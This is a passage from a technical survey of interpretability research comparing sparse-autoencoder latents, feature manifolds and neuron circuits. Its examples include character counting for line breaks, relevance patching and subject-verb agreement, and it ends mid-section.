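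Pooling with a cutoff can give different results depending on which latent comes first. For example, if three latents lie in one plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, neighbours have a cosine of 0.77 and the outer two have a cosine of 0.17. With a cutoff between these values, the pool keeps the latents at 0 and 80 degrees if the one at 0 comes first, but only the latent at 40 degrees if that one comes first. Pooling also compares only directions, so it may discard a latent that is active on different inputs from the one it keeps. Finally, the new SAE's latents drift during further training, so anyone with an explanation in terms of the old latents has to match those to the new ones again.

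### Unstable latents and the subspaces they share

A pool of stable latents leaves out the unstable ones, which in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs were active on about 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable latents. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned spelling more often, with 38.9 percent containing the word "substring", compared with 11.3 percent for stable latents.

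Suvorikova and colleagues' results on GPT-2 and two other models are consistent with this. The weakest latents, which together had 10 percent of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the transport cost between seeds. However, a latent with a small average effect may still be important for some behaviours. An account of how a model spells or rhymes, for example, might depend on latents that a pool discards. Paulo and Belrose also found that many latents without a counterpart had clear descriptions, so a clear description is not evidence that another SAE would contain the same latent.

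In Gerasimov and colleagues' setup, more training reduced the share of unstable latents until it levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE has a larger effect. SAEs with the $\lVert z\rVert_1$ penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK SAEs at a similar sparsity. Stability is still a sign that a dictionary reflects something the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although automated descriptions of the latents could still score well.

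Unstable latents that don't match individually may still occupy the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one SAE and measured how well they accounted for the unstable latents of another. These directions did almost as well as the other SAE's own main directions. The two sets of unstable latents seem to divide up a shared subspace in different ways.

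Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simulation with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. With so many features in two dimensions, many different sets of latents can describe the plane about equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns. They don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

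The shared subspace in GPT-2 is also very large. By their measure, the unstable latents spread over 59 to 65 percent of the available dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500 of 768. A subspace that large may be reproducible, but it is far too broad to work as a single variable in an explanation.

### When to merge latents and when to use a subspace

Two latents can become one variable in a combined explanation if removing either one changes the output in nearly the same way. The layer error is a quick first check, but the cosine of the decoder directions is not enough on its own. If one latent corresponds to a group, the variable should stand for the group's summed contribution, and the group's members can remain as finer variables below it. Absorbed latents should stay separate. In the combined explanation for the earlier example, the L latent and part of the lion latent would both carry the feature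 "starts with L" in the second SAE.

When individual latents fail these tests, a small subspace may still pass. In the toy network, a latent along $h_1$ is not interchangeable with one along $u$. But $h_1$ and $h_2$ span the same plane as $u$ and $v$, so swapping the plane has the same effect whichever pair we use to define it. For larger networks, we can take the directions of a few unmatched latents in one dictionary and measure how much of the other dictionary's unmatched directions lies within their span. The baseline for this overlap is the share expected by chance. In $n$ dimensions, a random direction has on average $m/n$ of its squared length in any given subspace of $m$ dimensions. In GPT-2 small, that is about 1 percent for a subspace of 10 dimensions and 65 percent for one of 500. An overlap of 70 percent would therefore be strong evidence of a shared subspace with 10 dimensions,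 but almost no evidence with 500.

An interchange intervention on the whole subspace can then test whether it carries the variable. Moving to a subspace weakens the explanation, because it can no longer include claims that a latent is active on a certain kind of input, only claims about what the subspace carries as a whole. A shared subspace also does not show how values are arranged inside it, and some properties, such as days of the week, may lie along a curve. If neither the latents nor a small subspace can be matched, the combined explanation should keep the latents as they are and state that only one SAE contained them.

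## Translating between separate features and continuous geometry

Latents with no one-to-one match in another dictionary are sometimes pieces of one continuous shape. An SAE may represent a continuous quantity, such as a person's age or the length of a line, with a family of latents, each active over part of the range. A second account of the same activations might describe a curve, with each point standing for one value. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold. To combine the two accounts, we need to know which combinations of latents correspond to which points on the curve.

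### Counting characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, give both kinds of account for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. They studied how it predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. In their main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which with the space before it would take the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a newline first. If the next word were "tin", it would fit, because the line would reach only 46.

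Tokens do not come with character counts, so the model has to work out four quantities:

- the number of characters in the current line
- the line width, which it can infer from earlier lines
- the number of characters remaining
- the length of the next word

To find latents for these quantities, Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents can span several layers. Ten of its latents respond to the number of characters in the current line. Two of them are active on the last word of the example, one covering counts from about 35 to 55 and the other from about 45 to 65. Latents for higher counts cover wider ranges.

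For each count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the same residual stream activations after layer 2. These averages formed a twisting curve in a six-dimensional subspace that captured 95 percent of their variance. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten latents alone, the result followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. For most counts, two latents are active, and their relative strength gives the position between them.

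The counts lie along a curve, although a linear probe can also predict the count from the activations with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues explain that the model would need some very large activations to keep 150 values distinct along one direction. A curve can keep neighbouring values apart while all its points stay at a similar distance from the origin.

### How attention heads compare two counts

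An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token. It attends most to tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. In Haiku, newline tokens carry information about the width of the line they end. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare this width with the number of characters so far in the current line.

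In the residual stream, the directions for a character count and for an equal line width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. A boundary head's query and key matrices rotate the count and width curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The head therefore attends to the newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

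One such head is not enough, because its output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the relevant values. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

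*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports the same kind of alignment in Llama 3.1 70B. Three of the model's attention heads compare the current position with a target length, for example when the model has to write a sentence of exactly ten words.

### What the interventions support

Gurnee and colleagues removed the count subspace from an early layer and found a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. They also changed the count at the end of the aluminum example by subtracting the average activations for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. Making this change inside the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model predicted a newline.

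A third experiment tested the counting heads, some of which also attend to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the example drew these heads' attention away from the newlines and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character sequences the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

The first two experiments show that the subspace matters, but they don't favour either account of what is inside it. The average for a given count is a point on the curve and also close to a weighted sum of two latents, so both accounts predict that swapping these averages will change the count.

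*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the curve itself matters by replacing activations in Llama 3.1 8B with points along a path from one weekday, month, letter or age to another. The model's answers moved through the intermediate values in order when the path followed the fitted curve. When the path was a straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent values, and sometimes an unrelated token became more likely than any of the values. This is good evidence that the curve matters, because both paths had the same endpoints.

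### A circle with eight latents

A small example makes the translation exact. Suppose a network represents an angle $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and eight latents have decoder directions at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°. Number them 0 to 7. If $\theta$ lies $\varphi$ degrees past latent $j$, with $\varphi$ less than 45, then two latents can reconstruct the point exactly:

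$$z_j = \frac{\sin(45^\circ-\varphi)}{\sin 45^\circ}, \qquad z_{j+1} = \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin 45^\circ}$$

At 60°, for example, latent 1 is 0.71 and latent 2 is 0.37. The usual SAE encoder, a ReLU applied to a linear function, can only approximate these values. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle, and the latents divided the circle into arcs.

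Now let the next layer rotate the point by 45°. In the geometric account this is one operation:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x'\\y'\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos45^\circ & -\sin45^\circ\\ \sin45^\circ & \cos45^\circ\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}$$

In the feature account, a 45° rotation takes eight links, one from each latent to the next, with latent 7 linked to latent 0. If the starting angle is 60°, latents 2 and 3 take the values 0.71 and 0.37 after the rotation, which gives the correct angle of 105°.

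The eight links are this simple only because the rotation matches the spacing of the latents. For a rotation of 30°, only one number changes in the geometric account. In the feature account, each latent has to feed two latents instead of one, which makes sixteen links. For an input at 60°, these links activate latents 1, 2 and 3 with values of 0.26, 0.63 and 0.26. The latents' directions, weighted by these values, add up to the correct point at 90°, but the formula above would represent that point with latent 2 alone.

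The gap is larger when a head compares two angles. If the head rotates the first by 45° and takes the dot product with the second, the score is $\cos(\theta_2-\theta_1-45^\circ)$, which is highest when the second angle is 45° ahead. To write this score using latents, we need a weight for each of the 64 pairs of latents, and 48 of those weights are nonzero.

### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a complexity tax. They argue that a feature account can be true but needlessly complicated, because it describes one simple operation as many small interactions. With 24 latents on the circle, describing a 45° rotation would take 24 links, although the network would still be performing a single rotation.

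The geometric account also takes effort, since someone has to find the curve and work out what its points represent. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with probes and activation patching, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They learned from the latents that the model represents the current count separately from the line width, and developed the geometric description afterwards.

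A linear map can slide a circle along itself, but no linear map can do this for most curves that twist through several dimensions. The curve in Haiku allows it at least approximately, which is why a single head can shift every count by about the same amount. Researchers should test whether a curve has this property before claiming that the geometric account is simpler.

### Translating in each direction

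To go from latents to geometry, we find the latents whose activations change as a quantity varies. For each value of the quantity, we add up their contributions, $\sum_j z_jd_j$, and average over inputs with that value. We fit a curve through the averages and label its points with the values. The alignment map assigns any new activation the value of the nearest point on the curve.

Translating separate latents into a curve loses whatever the latents represent besides the quantity. In Haiku, three latents all respond to character counts of roughly 20 to 45. One is active for all line widths, another is more active on long lines, and a third is more active on lines close to their limit. A curve for the count alone merges the three. Mapping an activation to the nearest point on the curve also discards its distance from the origin, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as the model's confidence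 in its count.

We translate geometry into latents by choosing points on the curve as decoder directions and stating how active each latent should be at every value. This loses the arrangement of the latents. A list of eight latents does not record that latent 7 is next to latent 0, or that only neighbours should be active together. If latents 0 and 4 are both fully active, they cancel, leaving a point at the centre that represents no angle.

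Translating a continuous shape into separate latents can also lose accuracy. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds, varying dimension and curvature independently. The number of dimensions determined how quickly wider dictionaries improved the reconstruction, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest width. A combined explanation that uses latents for a sharply curved shape should therefore keep an error term.

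Gurnee and colleagues claim that the two descriptions are sometimes equivalent, apart from reconstruction error. This is true in the circle example as long as the latents take only the values that the formula gives, because each angle then corresponds to one set of activations.

The two descriptions stop being equivalent when we intervene on single latents. If we try to change the angle from 0° to 90° by turning latent 2 fully on without turning latent 0 off, we get the point $(1,1)$, which is at 45° and outside the circle. We can't predict what happens at such a point from an account of the angle alone. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that this is one reason steering a model with individual latents often fails. To test the translation fairly, we would swap the whole family of latents between two inputs, separately swap the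 subspace, and compare the outputs.

### Do sparse autoencoders capture these shapes?

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. In capture, a small group of latents spans the space containing the manifold, and the same latents are active at every point. In tiling, different latents cover different regions. Two latents with values $1+\cos\theta$ and $1+\sin\theta$ could capture the circle if the decoder's constant term subtracted 1 from each coordinate.

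The usual sparsity penalty favours tiling. If all angles are equally common, the two latents that capture the circle have an average total activation of 2. When latents tile the circle instead, the formula for neighbouring latents gives an average total of 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24, so adding latents keeps lowering the penalty, but by less and less.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined how they represented quantities such as years, temperatures and days of the week. None achieved compact capture, in which a small group of latents accounts for a whole manifold. Reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as the researchers included more latents than its space has dimensions, and it levelled off only well beyond that number. They call this regime dilution, because the manifold's shape is preserved but spread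 across many partly redundant latents.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used publicly available SAEs to study line breaking, selecting latents that respond to position in a line. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, projecting the activations onto the span of these latents' directions left the count curve almost unchanged. The match was worse in GPT-2, which also predicts newlines poorly. These results are still compatible with dilution, because the projection uses only the latents' directions and ignores their activation values.

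#### Several valid dictionaries

A manifold can have more than one good dictionary. If we shift all eight latents on the circle by 22.5°, the new set reconstructs every point just as well. A latent in the first set has a decoder similarity of 0.92 with its nearest counterpart in the second, and an activation similarity of 0.73 if all angles are equally common. Both are above the usual cutoff of 0.7. But the layer error from the previous section is 0.65, far above the limit of 0.25, so the two latents are not interchangeable, even though both dictionaries span the same plane.

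Bhalla and colleagues propose that this explains why SAEs with different seeds learn different latents. That explanation would fit the finding that unstable latents share a reproducible subspace, though a shared subspace alone does not show that a manifold causes the instability.

Gurnee and colleagues found less freedom in how latents divide the range of counts in line breaking. Latents from dictionaries of three sizes covered very similar ranges, and the researchers call this division "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the start of the line provides a natural anchor. A circle has no such starting point, so both findings can be right.

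The similarity across sizes is also relevant to the concern that large SAEs may miss rarer features. If finer tiling keeps reducing the loss, an SAE may use its latents on a few common manifolds instead. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. But when they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the benefit of extra latents soon levelled off. They leave open which case describes real models. The counting latents in Haiku show no sign of the problem.

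### When the translation fails

The method above assumes that we know which quantity varies and can label inputs with its values. This is easy for character counts and weekdays. For a concept such as irony, there may be no agreed scale, in which case we would not know which averages to compute or how many dimensions the shape should have. Gurnee and colleagues relied on latents alone for the parts of the computation that concern the meaning of words.

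Without labels, one can look for groups of latents whose activations depend on one another. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates, for each pair of latents, whether one being active makes the other more or less likely to be active, after accounting for the rest. Negative dependence is also informative, because latents that tile a manifold often exclude one another. The method recovered known groups for colours and temperature and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by decoder similarity did not work.

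They describe the method as a workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things. On the years manifold, for example, some latents respond to the final digit, so they activate once every ten years and do not correspond to one stretch of a curve from early to late years. Automatic descriptions are not a reliable substitute, since T-Tech found that they often missed the role of latents that track position.

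Even a well-fitted curve may leave out part of the mechanism. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied line breaking in Llama 3.1 8B, where the character count lies on a helix in three dimensions. Removing those dimensions sharply increased the model's errors, while removing three random ones had little effect. The researchers then trained the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct outputs, and its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3.

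Copying the cleaner helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so the shape of the helix does not explain most of this improvement. Copying other low-dimensional parts of the trained model's activations, or activations from later layers, recovered much more. Therefore, although the helix is necessary for the behaviour, training also changed something outside it that affects accuracy. A combined explanation of line breaking in Llama can use the helix for the count, but it needs other variables to account for the model's errors.

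## Comparing a circuit of neurons with a circuit of learned features

Researchers have traced subject–verb agreement in circuits of learned features and in circuits of neurons. The feature circuits were much smaller in earlier comparisons, but later work removed most of the difference by measuring the neurons differently.

### The gap in Pythia-70M

In 2024, Marks and colleagues explained most of the behaviour with fewer than 100 nodes when they used latents, but needed about 1,500 to explain half of it with neurons. Ablating a few nodes of the latent circuit eliminated the model's performance, but they had to ablate hundreds of neurons to get the same effect.

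Marks and colleagues chose the nodes by estimating how much each one affects the output. The exact effect of a node is the change in the score when we replace its activation with its activation on a paired sentence whose subject has the other grammatical number. Measuring this takes a separate run for each node, so researchers usually estimate it from gradients. Attribution patching multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the score, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every node. This method underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two activations.

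The comparison therefore depended on two choices besides the unit: which numbers to count as neurons, and how to estimate their effects.

### Before and after the down projection

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on Llama 3.1 8B, with four constructions:

| Construction | Example | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
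| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

For each construction, they selected nodes using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. The metric was the logit (the model's raw score for a token) of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. They used mean ablation to compute faithfulness and completeness. They counted the same unit at two token positions as two nodes.

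Earlier comparisons used coordinates from after the down projection, the last matrix in an MLP. Suppose that one neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and that the down projection spreads its activation evenly over $n$ coordinates, which later layers add up. A circuit then needs only one node to capture the whole effect before the projection, but $n/2$ nodes to capture half of it afterward.

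In Llama, using activations from before the projection cut circuit size about a hundredfold, which Arora and colleagues attribute to the privileged basis there. Consistent with that explanation, node scores were more spread out before the projection, so the highest-scoring nodes accounted for more of the total. But with integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of latents.

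### How RelP scores a neuron

Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by replacing integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP). Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues developed the same method concurrently in *RelP* (2025). RelP addresses a weakness of ordinary gradients, which describe only very small changes. Llama's MLPs use the function $\text{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At $x = -1.28$ its output is $-0.28$ but its slope is zero, so a gradient assigns $x$ no credit. RelP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, here 0.22, and assigns $x$ a credit of $-1.28 \times 0.22 = -0.28$.

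For a circuit of neurons, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a sentence $x$ and on its paired sentence $x'$, and record each neuron's activation in both runs.
2. Simplify the model around its run on $x$ by freezing parts of its nonlinear operations. Each SiLU keeps the value of $\sigma$ that it had in that run, each normalisation step keeps its divisor, and each attention head keeps its attention weights.
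3. Halve the gradient wherever the MLP multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input.
4. Send the gradient of the score backwards through the simplified model, which gives one coefficient for every neuron.
5. Multiply each coefficient by the difference in that neuron's activation between the two sentences, and average over all pairs.
6. Keep the neurons with the highest scores and test them as a circuit in the original model.

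If $v(x)$ is a neuron's activation and $\tilde m$ is the score computed by the simplified model, steps 4 and 5 give

$$\text{RelP}(v) = \mathbb E\left[\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial \tilde m(x)}{\partial v}\right]$$

Step 3 is necessary because Llama computes each neuron's activation as a product of two numbers. If these are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient and adding the results gives $3\times2 + 2\times3 = 12$. Without this correction, credit would double every time it passed back through an MLP.

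Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked such estimates against the exact effects of replacing activations on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on a benchmark whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, where its average error in Llama 3.1 equaled that of a version of attribution patching. So RelP's advantage depends on which parts of the model are scored.

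RelP found a circuit of about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement, so circuits of latents were no longer clearly smaller. RelP also needed only one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. Because RelP freezes the attention weights, its scores leave out a neuron's effect on where a head attends and cannot explain the attention pattern. If the circuit omits a neuron that matters in this way, the final test in the original model can still show that something is missing.

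### What the smaller circuits settle

RelP alone does not seem to be enough for neurons to match latents. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied it to Pythia-70M, following Marks and colleagues' setup, and still needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half the behaviour. To measure how much of that gap came from the choice of coordinates, someone would have to repeat the test on Pythia with activations taken before the down projection. The evidence that neurons can match latents comes from larger models with a different kind of MLP. Arora and colleagues found similar results in two Gemma 2 models, where wider SAEs made little difference.

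Even so, the original comparison shows that a difference in measurement can look like a difference between units. Before concluding that two decompositions conflict, we should check where each was measured and how its nodes were selected.

Two circuits of equal size can differ in how easy they are to understand. A neuron's activation in Llama can be positive or negative, and the two signs may have unrelated meanings. One neuron in the agreement circuit has a strongly positive activation on the English word "it" and a strongly negative one on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

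The contents of the circuits are more informative than their sizes. In Marks and colleagues' circuit for agreement across a relative clause, some latents detect the grammatical number of the subject, others detect the start of the intervening phrase, and later ones promote a singular or plural verb. In Llama's neuron circuit for prepositional phrases, neurons in the middle layers represent the number of the noun at "secretaries" and "near", and neurons in the last layers represent the number of the verb at "cars". Both circuits therefore represent the noun's number first and the verb's number later. Arora and colleagues do not describe neurons that detect the start of the phrase. Attention may detect it in Llama, or the two models may differ.

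### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers have compared the intermediate steps more closely for another task, answering the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could first recall Texas and then its capital, or it could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method first used to trace this behaviour. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and graphs how the active latents contribute to one another and to the output on a particular prompt. The graphs of this behaviour, from Claude Haiku and another closed model, showed two hops.

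Arora and colleagues then used neurons to trace 50 such questions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, which had also appeared in the circuit of latents: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, as the two-hop account predicts. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer, so there is less evidence for that step. Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of the 50 questions.

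The researchers knew the earlier categories when they chose 23 neurons out of 257, which makes the close match between the groups weaker evidence. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by grouping the neurons automatically. Without intervention, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Ablating a group that the program labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma", the first word of another state's capital, to 22.1 percent. Ablating a group associated with capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 percent. Most groups had little effect when ablated alone, but these two results support the same two hops.

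*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small Boolean network with a known mechanism to show that cross-layer transcoders can rewrite a chain of several hops as a sum of single hops. The usual sparsity penalties favor this because one early latent can write to all later layers, replacing a chain that would need several active latents. The transcoder circuit for the Dallas question has two hops despite this bias, so the intermediate step is less likely to be an artifact of the method, although the circuit may still omit other steps.

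The two explanations share the same coarse algorithm, in which Dallas leads to Texas, the request for a capital leads to "say a capital", and together they lead to Austin. But one explanation describes Claude models and the other describes Llama, so we can't infer from their agreement that any particular latent corresponds to a particular group of neurons. To establish that, we would have to trace both circuits in one model and translate between them.

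### Translating through the weights

If an SAE reconstructs the output of an MLP, we can use the weights to calculate how much each neuron contributes to each latent. Let $a_n$ be the activation of neuron $n$ and $w_n$ its column of the down projection, so the neuron adds $a_nw_n$ to the MLP's output. If latent $j$ has encoder direction $e_j$, the neuron adds $a_n(e_j\cdot w_n)$ to the latent's value before the SAE's nonlinearity.

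We can translate the scores as well. Let $g$ be the gradient of the behaviour's score with respect to the MLP's output, from either ordinary backpropagation or RelP, and let $\Delta$ mark the difference between two paired sentences. Then

$$\sum_n (g\cdot w_n)\,\Delta a_n \;=\; \sum_j (g\cdot d_j)\,\Delta z_j \;+\; g\cdot\Delta\varepsilon$$

The left side sums the neurons' scores, and the right side sums the scores of the latents and the error term. The two sums are equal because both describe the same change in the MLP's output. If they differ in practice, the two circuits used different gradients or one calculation has a mistake.

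For example, suppose three neurons have output columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and their activations change by 2, 1 and 1. The output then changes by $(3,2)$. Let $g = (1,-1)$. Suppose the SAE has one latent, active on both sentences, with encoder and decoder direction $(0.8,0.6)$. The latent's activation changes by 3.6, which leaves an error of $(0.12,-0.16)$ in the SAE's reconstruction of the output change.

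| | Contribution to the latent | Score | Part through the latent | Part through the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.12 | −1.12 |
| Neuron 3 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| Total | 3.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Neuron 3 supplies more than a third of the latent's change but has no effect on the score. A circuit of neurons would leave it out, even though it helps activate a latent that belongs in the circuit of latents. So two correct circuits can fail to match node by node, and a translation between them should include the strength of every link instead of a list of pairs.

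This calculation does not work for a transcoder, because its latents are computed from the MLP's input rather than from the neurons. We can still compare what the neurons and latents write to the residual stream, or when they are active.

### Translating through co-activation

Translating by co-activation means finding the inputs on which a latent is active and averaging each neuron's activation over them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested a version of this method where the sparse units were known. They trained a small language model on children's stories. Its MLPs had 8,192 neurons each, of which only eight could be active on a token. They then trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. In this test, the sparse neurons stand in for latents, and the imitation stands in for a normal model's MLP.

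For each sparse neuron, about 20 ordinary neurons accounted for 80 percent of the average activation. Each ordinary neuron drew 80 percent of its total from about 150 sparse neurons. A circuit of a few sparse neurons can therefore correspond to a much larger group of ordinary neurons, each of which also takes part in many other computations.

The weights supported this translation. Korznikov and colleagues predicted each ordinary neuron's weights by averaging the weights of the sparse neurons, with more strongly linked neurons counting for more. The predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the real weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the links. This is good evidence that the links are real, but it also shows that co-activation alone does not determine the weights.

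Results from the same model give a reason to prefer transcoders for this purpose. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the sparse layer and looked in each for the closest match to each neuron's output direction. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, although the SAE had enough latents to represent the layer exactly. A transcoder has to predict the layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE only has to reconstruct the output.

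In Llama, we should average a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because they could otherwise cancel. Units that are active together can also affect the output differently. To account for this, the ADAG method of Arora and colleagues gives each unit two profiles, one for how much each input token contributes to the unit's activation and one for how much the unit contributes to each possible output. Let $A$ and $C$ be the cosine similarities of two units' input and output profiles, with negative values set to zero. Their combined similarity is $2AC/(A+C)$, or zero if both are zero. Two units that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore score zero. ADAG uses this measure to group neurons, but it could also be used to compare a group of neurons with a latent.

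### What to do with the error term

In the worked example, the SAE's error term makes up only 0.3 percent of the squared change in the MLP's output but accounts for 28 percent of the effect. An SAE's reconstruction quality is therefore a poor measure of how much of a behaviour its latents explain, so we have to score the error term separately.

Marks and colleagues include an error node for each SAE at each token position. When they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the model's performance fell severely, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the same pattern with RelP. Much of the latent circuit's faithfulness therefore depends on nodes that nobody has interpreted. Arora and colleagues also count an error term as one node, which makes circuits of latents look smaller in a comparison of size.

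When we ablate a latent, we have to keep the error $h - \hat h$ at its value from the original run. Recalculating it after changing $\hat h$ would restore the original activations and make every latent appear useless. Circuit tracing with transcoders also relies on a saved error. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a local replacement model that adds the reconstruction error back, so the MLP outputs on the traced prompt stay the same. The *circuit-tracer* library computes the error's direct effects on latents and on the output, as it does for input tokens. These effects show where the error matters but not what produced it.

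The neuron circuit can sometimes fill this gap. For an SAE on an MLP's output, the last column of the table shows which neurons account for the error's effect. A combined explanation can use latents for the part they reconstruct and neurons for the rest, as long as it does not count a neuron's contribution through a latent twice. An error in the residual stream is harder to break down because it can also include contributions from attention and earlier layers. If neurons do not account for the error, the explanation should keep it as a separate, unexplained variable and report the circuit's faithfulness with and without it.

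## Reconciling different circuits for the same behaviour

Two searches over the same nodes, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, can return circuits that share few edges even though both reproduce the behaviour. Unlike the tiny XOR network discussed earlier, a language model has too many possible circuits to check them all, so researchers compare a sample of them.

Two papers from 2026 draw nearly opposite conclusions from such samples. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single task has many distinct mechanisms, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou and colleagues, 2026) argues that circuits can look different but perform the same computation.

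### Many subsets with nearly the same sum

Attention heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream, so a model's preference for an answer is roughly a sum of contributions from the edges of its graph. Suppose six edges contribute 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 to the preference for the correct name, and the model picks that name whenever the total is at least 7. The full model's total is 15, which is 8 more than it needs.

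One search might return $\{4,3\}$, and another might return $\{3,2,2\}$, using the other 3. Both reach 7, and they share no edges. We can then test various combinations:

| Edges we keep | Total | Correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| First circuit, $\{4,3\}$ | 7 | Yes |
| Second circuit, $\{3,2,2\}$ | 7 | Yes |
| Everything except the first circuit | 8 | Yes |
| Everything except the second circuit | 8 | Yes |
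| Union of the two circuits | 14 | Yes |
| Intersection of the two circuits | 0 | No |
| Everything except both circuits | 1 | No |

The intersection is empty, so the circuits have no common core. The model still works when either circuit is removed, but fails when both are removed. The union also gives the correct answer, but this is weak evidence because any set containing a passing circuit does so here. The union's total of 14 out of 15 is more informative, since it means the two circuits together account for nearly everything.

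We would find more circuits if we kept searching. Of the 64 subsets of these edges, 39 pass. Ten of those are minimal, meaning they fail if we remove any edge. Each of the five larger edges belongs to five of these ten circuits, and the smallest belongs to three.

So many circuits pass partly because the criterion is lenient. Each of the two original circuits has perfect accuracy, but a faithfulness of only 7/15 (0.47) if we score the total instead. If we required a total of at least 14, only the full set of six edges and the set without the smallest edge would pass.

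### What the theorem assumes

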